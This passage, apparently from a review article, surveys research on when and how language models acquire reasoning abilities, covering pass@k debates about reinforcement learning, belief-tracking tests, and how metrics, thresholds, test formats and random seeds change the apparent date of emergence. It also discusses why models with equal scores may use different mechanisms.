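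Some of the credit belongs to the word "Wait,". On a cleaned version of GSM8K, the researchers compared it with no added words and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × accuracy when told of a mistake + (1 − e) × accuracy without explicit reflection or added words

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly reflects. If e is 0.4, and the model is right in 50% of the answers where it reflects and 20% of the others, its overall accuracy is 32%. When checkpoints responded to "Wait," by objecting, they did as well as when the prompt stated that there was a mistake. Later checkpoints objected more often.

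Models did much worse with their own errors. The researchers took questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong and gave each checkpoint its own failed attempt. At least one correction occurred in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, the rate of explicit reflection correlated with computation at 0.75, but accuracy correlated with it at only 0.26. Later checkpoints were more likely to write that they had made a mistake, but not much more likely to fix it. Every chain in both tests contained an error, so a model that objected to every chain would appear to be good at detecting errors. Including correct chains would show whether the checkpoints could distinguish them from flawed ones.

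### True and false beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues, whose BLiMP results appear in the previous section, also tested whether OLMo 2 models could infer what a person believes. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. If Ed doesn't see this, he has a false belief and will look in the hall, but if he does, he has a true belief and will look in the study. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "hall" and "study" after either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, and varied the order in which the places appeared so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the last one.

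The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, within 25 billion training tokens, but its belief scores did not settle above chance until at least 300 billion. (The main text gives the figure as 12.5% of the data, which would be about 500 billion.) Even then, the belief scores continued to fluctuate.

The researchers tested 50 checkpoints at each of four model sizes, and gave credit only when the model answered correctly with both wordings. The scores for true and false beliefs moved apart during pretraining. Smaller models ended up better at true beliefs and larger ones better at false beliefs.

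The table shows how often each model chose the original place, which was the hall in Ed's case. These percentages, calculated from the accuracies at the last pretraining checkpoint, make the reason clearer.

| Model size (parameters) | "goes to get", Ed saw the move | "goes to get", Ed did not see it | "thinks", Ed saw the move | "thinks", Ed did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23% | 25% | 25% | 29% |
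| 7 billion | 0% | 4% | 31% | 56% |
| 13 billion | 10% | 54% | 81% | 94% |
| 32 billion | 25% | 83% | 65% | 98% |
| Always correct | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model almost always chose the place where the keys actually were, whatever Ed had seen. It therefore scored 100% on true beliefs and 4% on false ones. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model showed nearly the opposite pattern. It scored 94% on false beliefs, better than the 83% that people scored in an earlier experiment, but only 19% on true ones.

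A model that keeps track of what Ed saw should answer differently depending on whether he saw the move. By this measure, the models improved with size. With "goes to get", whether Ed saw the move changed the 32-billion-parameter model's choices by 58 points and the smallest model's by 2. But no model came close to 100 points, and a test with only false beliefs would have made the two largest look far more capable than they were.

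Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned a pattern attached to the word "thinks". People often write "Ed thinks" when they believe Ed is wrong and "Ed knows" when they believe he is right. To test this idea, the researchers computed the average difference between a post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's activations for the two wordings. Adding this difference to stories with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks". The models had probably also read many similar stories, because this kind of test is famous in psychology. A search of the training data found no copies of the 192 test items, but the models could still have been familiar with the format.

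### Whether later training creates reasoning

Most chatbots' high scores in mathematics come partly from training done after pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates a new ability or makes an ability the model gained in pretraining more reliable.

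Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries, a measure called pass@64. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues. Models did much better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but their base models, which had only been through pretraining, often caught up when both had many attempts. On this view, the base models could already produce the correct solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions more frequent.

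Two newer papers support the view that pretraining sets the limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the largest gains in mathematics came from choosing among reasoning patterns already present in the pretraining data, and it observed no new patterns. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model pretrained only on flawless solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. A short period of later training did not teach it to, and full retraining worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. This agrees with Essential AI's finding that reflection begins in pretraining, and suggests that reflection depends on ordinary text containing mistakes and corrections. However, *Physics of Language Models* also accepts that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of solutions.

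In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the other side by applying reinforcement learning to a model's pretraining checkpoints. The model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical texts. After 4 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint raised this to about 18%. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them.

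Pass@32 rose as well, so the model began solving problems it had rarely or never solved before. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it produced most of the gain in pass@32, and reinforcement learning afterwards slightly reduced that gain. Bansal and colleagues think the fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving it less to discover. They conclude that the narrowing reported by others comes from the usual sequence of training stages rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But 32 attempts are too few to show that a solution is new, because they would usually not include one that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts.

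Chess allows a closer look because researchers can compute the probability a model assigns to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves.

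The moves that started below 5% could support either side. Shen and colleagues describe them as nearly absent before reinforcement learning, but a move with a 4% probability per attempt would appear at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time, so the model could already find it by the pass@k standard.

Among the chess models, those with lower loss at the end of pretraining did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematical text. However, in *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters and found diminishing returns from excessive pretraining and post-training. Continued pretraining on specialised text between these two stages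 was crucial for connecting them.

Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. A model may occasionally produce whole solutions, have mastered only the separate steps, or lack some of the steps. Qu tested these cases with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small language models on different combinations of the operations before applying reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy on chained problems before and after reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem.

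| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both separately, plus 100 chained examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Moving digits only, plus 300 chained examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

In the first row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 chained test problems in 64 attempts at each. Two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they produced no correct solutions for it to reward. Gemma improved because, according to its training records, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. This ability was rare but sufficient to learn from, and the 9,600 test attempts had not detected it.

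The last row resembles the composite tasks that emerged before their parts. These models had practised addition only inside chained problems. When Qu asked them only to add 3 to the first digit, they almost always failed, although they did the same addition correctly in some of their chained solutions. A test of addition alone would therefore have dated the skill too late.

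## How metrics, thresholds and test formats move the date of emergence

Two researchers can disagree about when an ability emerged, or whether it emerged suddenly, because they score the same outputs from the same checkpoints differently. The question format and the random seed also affect the result.

### Exact answers and gradual gains

Many tests of reasoning give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of an exact match is then p⁵.

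| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

If a model has a probability p of getting each token of a five-token answer right, independently of the others, then raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 reduces the average number of wrong tokens by 1 each time. Exact match rises by 14 points the first time and by 42 the second, so its graph shows a slow start and then a jump. The length of the answer also changes when an ability appears to emerge. With a threshold of 80% exact match, the ability emerges when p reaches 0.8 if answers are one token long, but only when p reaches about 0.96 if they are five tokens long.

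Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge the claim that abilities emerge suddenly with model size. They supposed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of a correct token is exp(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ [exp(−loss per token)]ᴸ

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the larger models seemed to gain the ability abruptly. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. Tests with more questions also showed that the smaller models were above chance. A short test can miss this,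 since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labelled certain abilities as emergent. More than 92% of these cases appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability, however small its lead.

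The argument is about models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. It shows that gradual gains can produce a jump in exact match, but not that the underlying gains are always gradual. Exact match can still be a good measure, for example in arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. As Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, people often care about an all-or-nothing result.

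### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several groups have since found jumps in measures that have no cut-off. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. Scores on eight of the tasks improved from the start, but on the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese.

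For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the turning point remained. They also used the Brier score, a measure of error that adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). The score improved after that point, but it had also been improving before it. They warn that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. For example, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets a quarter of four-option questions right and has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it later puts 25% on every option, its score halves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct option.

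Snell and colleagues also found that emergence on MMLU persisted when they used the probability of the correct answer as the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and KL divergence. Continuous metrics also show a breakthrough in BERT, which a later section describes.

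The clearest example from ordinary pretraining comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They gave Pythia models a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number, and measured the probability the models assigned to the missing number. In one run of a 410-million-parameter model, described in the accompanying article *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval.

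Even a continuous measure such as probability can exaggerate a change, because probability depends exponentially on loss. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 7 to 5, 3 and 1, its probability goes from 0.001 to 0.007, 0.05 and 0.37, which looks flat at first and then steep. This does not fully account for the Pythia result, because a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.6, for instance, would mean that the loss on that token fell by about 4.1 between two neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they don't show whether the change took ten steps or all 1,000.

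### Fixed and relative thresholds

Even when researchers agree on a metric, they have to decide how high a score counts as having the ability. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that tasks emerge in a similar order across models, but this result depends on using the same accuracy threshold for every model. The paper's appendix compares four definitions of emergence across 36 pairs of models.

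| A task emerges when the model reaches | Average rank correlation between models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| half of its own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The researchers suggest that relative thresholds give misleading dates to weak models, which can reach a large share of a very low best score without being able to do the task. An invented example shows how this can reverse the order:

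| Model | Task | Best score | Tokens to reach 80% | Tokens to reach 80% of its best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | copying | 95% | 25 billion | 20 billion |
| Small | arithmetic | 10% | never | 10 billion |
| Large | copying | 100% | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Large | arithmetic | 90% | 500 billion | 400 billion |

With the fixed threshold, copying comes before arithmetic in both models. With the relative threshold, arithmetic comes first in the small model, because a score of 8% is enough to meet it.

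Tasks that a model never learns probably contribute as well. Under a fixed threshold they tie for last place, which raises the agreement. A relative threshold gives most of them separate dates, but the differences may reflect little more than noise in very low scores.

The researchers favour fixed thresholds. They propose that a model crosses one when the underlying computation starts to work, perhaps because the model has formed a circuit, a small set of connected components that suffices for the task. This is a hypothesis, because the comparison uses only accuracy. A relative threshold instead marks when a particular model made most of the progress it was ever going to make.

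### What an average hides

Metrics can create apparent jumps, but averaging can also hide real ones. Suppose a text contains 100 equal-sized groups of tokens, and the loss on each group drops suddenly by 2 at a different point in training. Each drop lowers the average loss by only 0.02, so the overall curve looks smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops with a method they call POLCA. It divides the loss in two ways. First it follows the loss on each token separately. Then it splits every change in that loss among directions in the space of the model's weights, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. The share that belongs to one direction is approximately

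share of the change ≈ slope of the token's loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it

with a correction for curvature. Adding up these shares over training gives each token one curve per direction, and the researchers group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. To get some digits of the sum right, the model must carry a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not pick out carrying. In the best of these groups, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000. None of the groups made from ordinary loss curves had a breakthrough after that, while just over a third of the POLCA groups did. The late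 breakthroughs therefore appeared only when the researchers split the loss by direction in weight space as well as by example.

A model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, gave similar results. Many of the POLCA groups matched grammatical patterns. One contained phrases that rename the noun before them, such as "a doctor" in "Ann, a doctor, arrived", and another contained similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Along one direction, when the loss on one of these groups fell, the loss on the other tended to rise.

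These breakthroughs are not the same as new abilities. A token can gain along one direction and lose as much along another, so the model's outputs need not change suddenly. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded about half the tokens because the loss on those tokens rose along it. Their formula dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however small the change. The method also needs frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, they measured the loss every 20 steps, far more often than Pythia's checkpoints would allow.

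Averaging over test questions can blur the date of emergence. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump in performance comes at different times for different examples of the same task, so they dated each ability from a single example. This makes the jump easy to locate, but the date may be wrong for the task as a whole.

### The same knowledge in different formats

A model may have the knowledge needed to answer a question but be unable to answer in the required form. Each MMLU question must be answered with the letter of one of four options, so guessing gives 25%. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 sets of random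 weights for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the resulting models scored close to zero, far below guessing, because they had not relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

This is another possible explanation for the late rise in MMLU scores that Du and colleagues saw. Their models may have had some of the knowledge before they could match it to an option. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same models improved from the start on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder questions in MMLU.

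Researchers often test checkpoints with few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples before the question. Snell and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning each checkpoint briefly on the task itself. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described the scores with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

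With fine-tuning, scores started to rise at a higher pretraining loss than with few-shot prompting, which means that the ability appeared in weaker checkpoints, from earlier in pretraining. With more fine-tuning examples, scores started to rise at a still higher loss. The shift was regular enough that the researchers could use it to predict the loss at which few-shot emergence would occur. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted this loss to within 0.1 on all four tasks they tried.

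Fine-tuning therefore gives an earlier date than prompting, but it's unclear whether the earlier date is correct. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the checkpoint already has or speeds up the formation of a new one. The dispute about reinforcement learning in the previous section comes from the same uncertainty.

One of their tasks, CoLA, asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. None of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had reached the point of emergence on it with few-shot prompts. Yet Pythia models with less than half as many parameters pass 82% of the pairs in BLiMP, which also tests acceptability. The comparison is rough because the sentences differ, but format probably explains much of the gap, since CoLA requires the model to state its judgement.

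When a model appears to learn a fact also depends on the test format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, across 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 100 of them from pretraining. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. They counted a fact as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. They counted a format as learned once the model knew a quarter of the facts in it.

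If the model stored each fact once and every format drew on that store, a fact should appear in a new format as soon as the model gets it right in another format and has learned to handle the new one. For example, if the model can complete "The capital of France is" at 200 billion tokens and learns to handle true-or-false statements at 300 billion, it should label "Paris is the capital of France" as true by 300 billion. Of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, 47.9% failed to appear on time at a threshold of 0.6. The figure was 50.9% at a threshold of 0.4 and 49.2% at 0.8. Facts that the model first produced in its own words usually carried over to the other formats, but facts that it first picked from a set of options often did not.

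The test is strict about timing, since a fact that arrives one checkpoint late counts as a failure. It is also lenient about when a format counts as learned. A model that knows only a quarter of the facts in a format may still be poor at that format, so its failures there don't necessarily mean that it stores facts separately. Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked inside four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and found small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one format. In one set of results, for countries' official languages, switching off these components reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed the other results by at most 8%. This supports their explanation, but results from finished models don't show how the separation arose. Either way, the date at which a model "learns" that Paris is the capital of France depends on how the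 question is phrased.

### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

The last source of variation is chance. Zhao and colleagues trained the 80 small Qwen models, which differed only in their random initial weights, on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. Some scored near zero, and the rest scored 25% or more. Their losses on MMLU also formed separate groups, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. But their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on the same mixture.

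The researchers found the same split in small transformers trained from scratch on addition. They trained 200 seeds at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some seeds did well and others failed. As the models grew, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. With one run per size, this gradual rise can easily look like a sharp threshold. If 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of seeds succeed at four successive sizes, there is a 23% chance that single runs will fail at the two smaller sizes and succeed at the two larger.

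A model that fails a test under one random seed may have learned a different rule. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence, and a simpler one, which depends on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

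Zhao and colleagues mostly compared models at the end of training. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked when abilities emerged, using ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In the number-copying task, every model at the two largest sizes succeeded, but some smaller ones never did. Among successful runs, the date of emergence varied widely between seeds, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* notes that runs of the same size had similar training loss even when their abilities differed. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss perform alike, but they compared different sizes rather than different seeds, and scored whole test sets rather than single examples.

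Baherwani and colleagues trace the jumps to attention. An attention head's pattern determines how much information each position takes from each earlier token. The researchers took the first checkpoint that solved a task and copied the attention patterns of individual heads into the checkpoint just before it, changing nothing else. In the number-copying task, two of the heads with the largest effect had learned clear patterns; one attended to the previous token and the other to the number to be copied. Transferring the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain in probability, so the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention heads supplied it.

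To see why learning such patterns takes so long, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task. The model reads 16 random zeros and ones and produces 16 more. Each output depends on whether a particular set of three inputs contains an odd number of ones, and the model must find that set among 560 possibilities. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever the model found the right inputs for one output. The order and timing of these drops varied between random seeds.

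The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, which is when there are the most possible sets of inputs (12,870 for eight out of 16). In that case the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it solved the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct inputs. More attention heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a larger model has more chances to find the right pattern early.

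This would explain both the sudden gains and the differences between seeds, but larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in more than their number of heads. The patterns in the artificial task also depend only on position, whereas copying a number from earlier in a text requires a head to respond to content. The transfer experiment moved each ability forward by a single checkpoint, in models with at most 410 million parameters and on tasks about as simple as repeating a string. Nobody has yet shown that attention also holds back harder abilities, such as solving GSM8K word problems.

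## Why equal scores do not show equal mechanisms

Two models with the same test score may work differently, even if a well-chosen metric and format make the score more reliable. Any test contains a limited number of inputs, and models that agree on all of them may follow different rules on others. Even if two models gave the same output for every possible input, they could compute it in different ways.

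### Rules that agree on the test

A model can choose between "is" and "are" by finding the subject of the sentence, or by using the nearest noun before the verb, which is simpler and usually works. Both rules give "The key is" and "The keys are". They give different verbs after "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. A third rule, using the first noun in the sentence, gives the right verb there but fails in some other sentences.

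| Start of the sentence | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | are | is | is |
| Behind the cabinets, the key | is | are | is |

On a test made only of sentences like "The key is", all three rules score 100%. If 5% of the sentences are like "The key to the cabinets is", the nearest-noun rule still scores 95%. Researchers can eliminate more rules by adding more kinds of sentence. But for any finite list, some rule gets every sentence on the list right and other sentences wrong. The extreme case is a model that has memorised the list.

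Experiments to find out which of two rules a model has learned therefore use two tests. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes a common design in which 100,000 training examples fit both rules. The usual test has 10,000 new examples that also fit both rules. The second test distinguishes the rules, using 10,000 examples for which only the rule based on sentence structure gives the right answer.

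### The same outputs from different computations

A test that looks only at outputs cannot distinguish two computations that always give the same output. For example, a program can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time or by calculating n(n + 1)/2. Its answers would be the same either way. The next section describes a real case, in which small networks learn different algorithms for modular addition.

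*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence to explain why equal scores do not show equal mechanisms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. Behavioural tests can support only weak equivalence.

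He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed an exact example from two systems of four units, each of which is either 0 or 1. In one system, every unit reads the other three and becomes 1 if an odd number of them are 1. In the other, each unit after the first copies the one before it. The researchers set the first unit to an input x₁ and read an output after two updates. Without noise, the output of the first system is

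(x₁ + x₃ + x₄) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₄) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄

Only whether this sum is odd or even matters, so the doubled terms drop out and the output equals x₁. The chain also outputs x₁, by passing it along. Both systems make random errors, and the researchers set the error rates so that each returns the input about 58% of the time. Trials that only set the input and read the output at this delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials. The two match only at this delay, so reading the output at other times might also separate them.

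He and colleagues also compared six language models of the same design, OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five others that differed from one another only in their seeds. All six completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name 98.9% to 99.8% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of some attention heads with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model prefer the other answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two each. At a 95% threshold, those five needed two or three.

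These counts show that equally accurate models can differ in how many heads carry the answer. They are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms, because two models could spread the same algorithm over different numbers of heads.

### Equal scores, different generalisation

Models with nearly the same score on the usual test can differ widely on a test designed to distinguish between mechanisms. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that gives the answer.

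On the usual test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the examples, so they would have looked alike even if their answers were compared one by one. The test that separated the runs included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that relies only on shared words will label it as following. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

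The runs did not divide neatly into those that understood the sentences and those that counted shared words. Even the best run was wrong on a third of the swapped pairs, and results in five of the test's six broad categories were fairly consistent. All of the variation comes from fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining as well might increase the variation, but did not test this.

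Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether models that generalise differently also occupy different regions in the space of possible weights. They took the same 100 models and mixed the weights of two at a time, A and B, in proportions α and 1 − α. If the mixtures also have low loss, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier:

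barrier = largest value over α of [loss(mixture) − α × loss(A) − (1 − α) × loss(B)]

On a refined version of this measure, 12 models formed a separate cluster. Those 12 averaged 83.9% on the usual test, close to the 84.4% average for the rest. On sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning, they averaged 9.6%, compared with 30.1% for the rest.

The half-point gap is small but consistent, so the usual test gave some information about which cluster a model belonged to. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the usual test separated the clusters better than the special test did. On a third, judging whether sentences are acceptable, only one of 48 models differed from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did better on the shared-word pairs. Longer pretraining may therefore reduce this kind of variation,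 although RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways.

The training data can also determine which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to put sentences into the present tense. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" becomes "smiles" if the verb agrees with its subject and "smile" if it agrees with the nearest noun. In each training sentence, the two nouns were either both singular or both plural, so both rules fitted every example.

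The researchers varied the share of training sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Every model scored perfectly on the usual test, whatever the share. But when the share was only 5%, most seeds did worse than chance on sentences whose subject and nearest noun differ in number, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". When the share reached half, most seeds got them right. The researchers suggest that following a subject across clauses of varying length makes it more efficient to represent the sentence's structure.

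Qin and colleagues found a similar effect when models learned to turn statements into questions, a task on which different seeds can learn different rules, as the previous section describes. The sentences with inserted clauses appeared only in a separate exercise, in which the model repeated a statement word for word. Without these sentences, none of the 50 seeds learned the rule based on sentence structure, but most did when the copying exercise consisted entirely of them.

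In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of split in a much simpler task. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every model reached at least 99% on the usual test. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, most models followed one rule or the other to varying degrees.

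A small third group of models judged these strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on the usual test, because it would fail on many of the strings there. A model may therefore use different rules for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Models pretrained on ordinary text seem to vary less. *From Parallels to Divergence* found that most minimal-pair scores barely depend on the seed, and that the few exceptions tend to have relatively low accuracy, around 75% in its two examples. Trott found that preferences between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him" varied less across seeds in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. Findings from small models on artificial tasks may therefore exaggerate how much large models differ.

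### The same score while the rule changes

A single model can also change its rule during training while its score on the usual test stays the same. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the question and tense tasks long after scores on the usual test had levelled off. When those scores first levelled off, models of the best depth averaged below 40% on separating sentences for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, the averages had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80%.

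Earlier researchers stopped training when the usual score stopped improving, and concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the rule based on sentence structure. Murty and colleagues attribute this conclusion partly to stopping too soon and partly to using models with too few or too many layers. Their curves average ten seeds, so a gradual rise could be the average of sudden changes that happened at different times in different models.

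Qin and colleagues followed individual runs and found that some moved back and forth between rules. They tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured instability by the average change in accuracy on the separating test:

instability = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

If accuracy goes from 90% to 20% to 80%, for example, it changes by 70 and then 60 points, an average of 65. Some seeds had large swings like these while their accuracy on the usual test was stable. Someone using only the usual test would conclude that the ability emerged at one point in training, although the rule based on sentence structure might appear, disappear and return after that point.

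Whether a run became stable depended partly on the variety of its training sentences. In one experiment, the researchers changed the number of different sentence structures in the copying exercise. With fewer than 5, the models were stable because they had memorised how to handle those structures. With 5 to 20, they tended to be unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the rule based on sentence structure.

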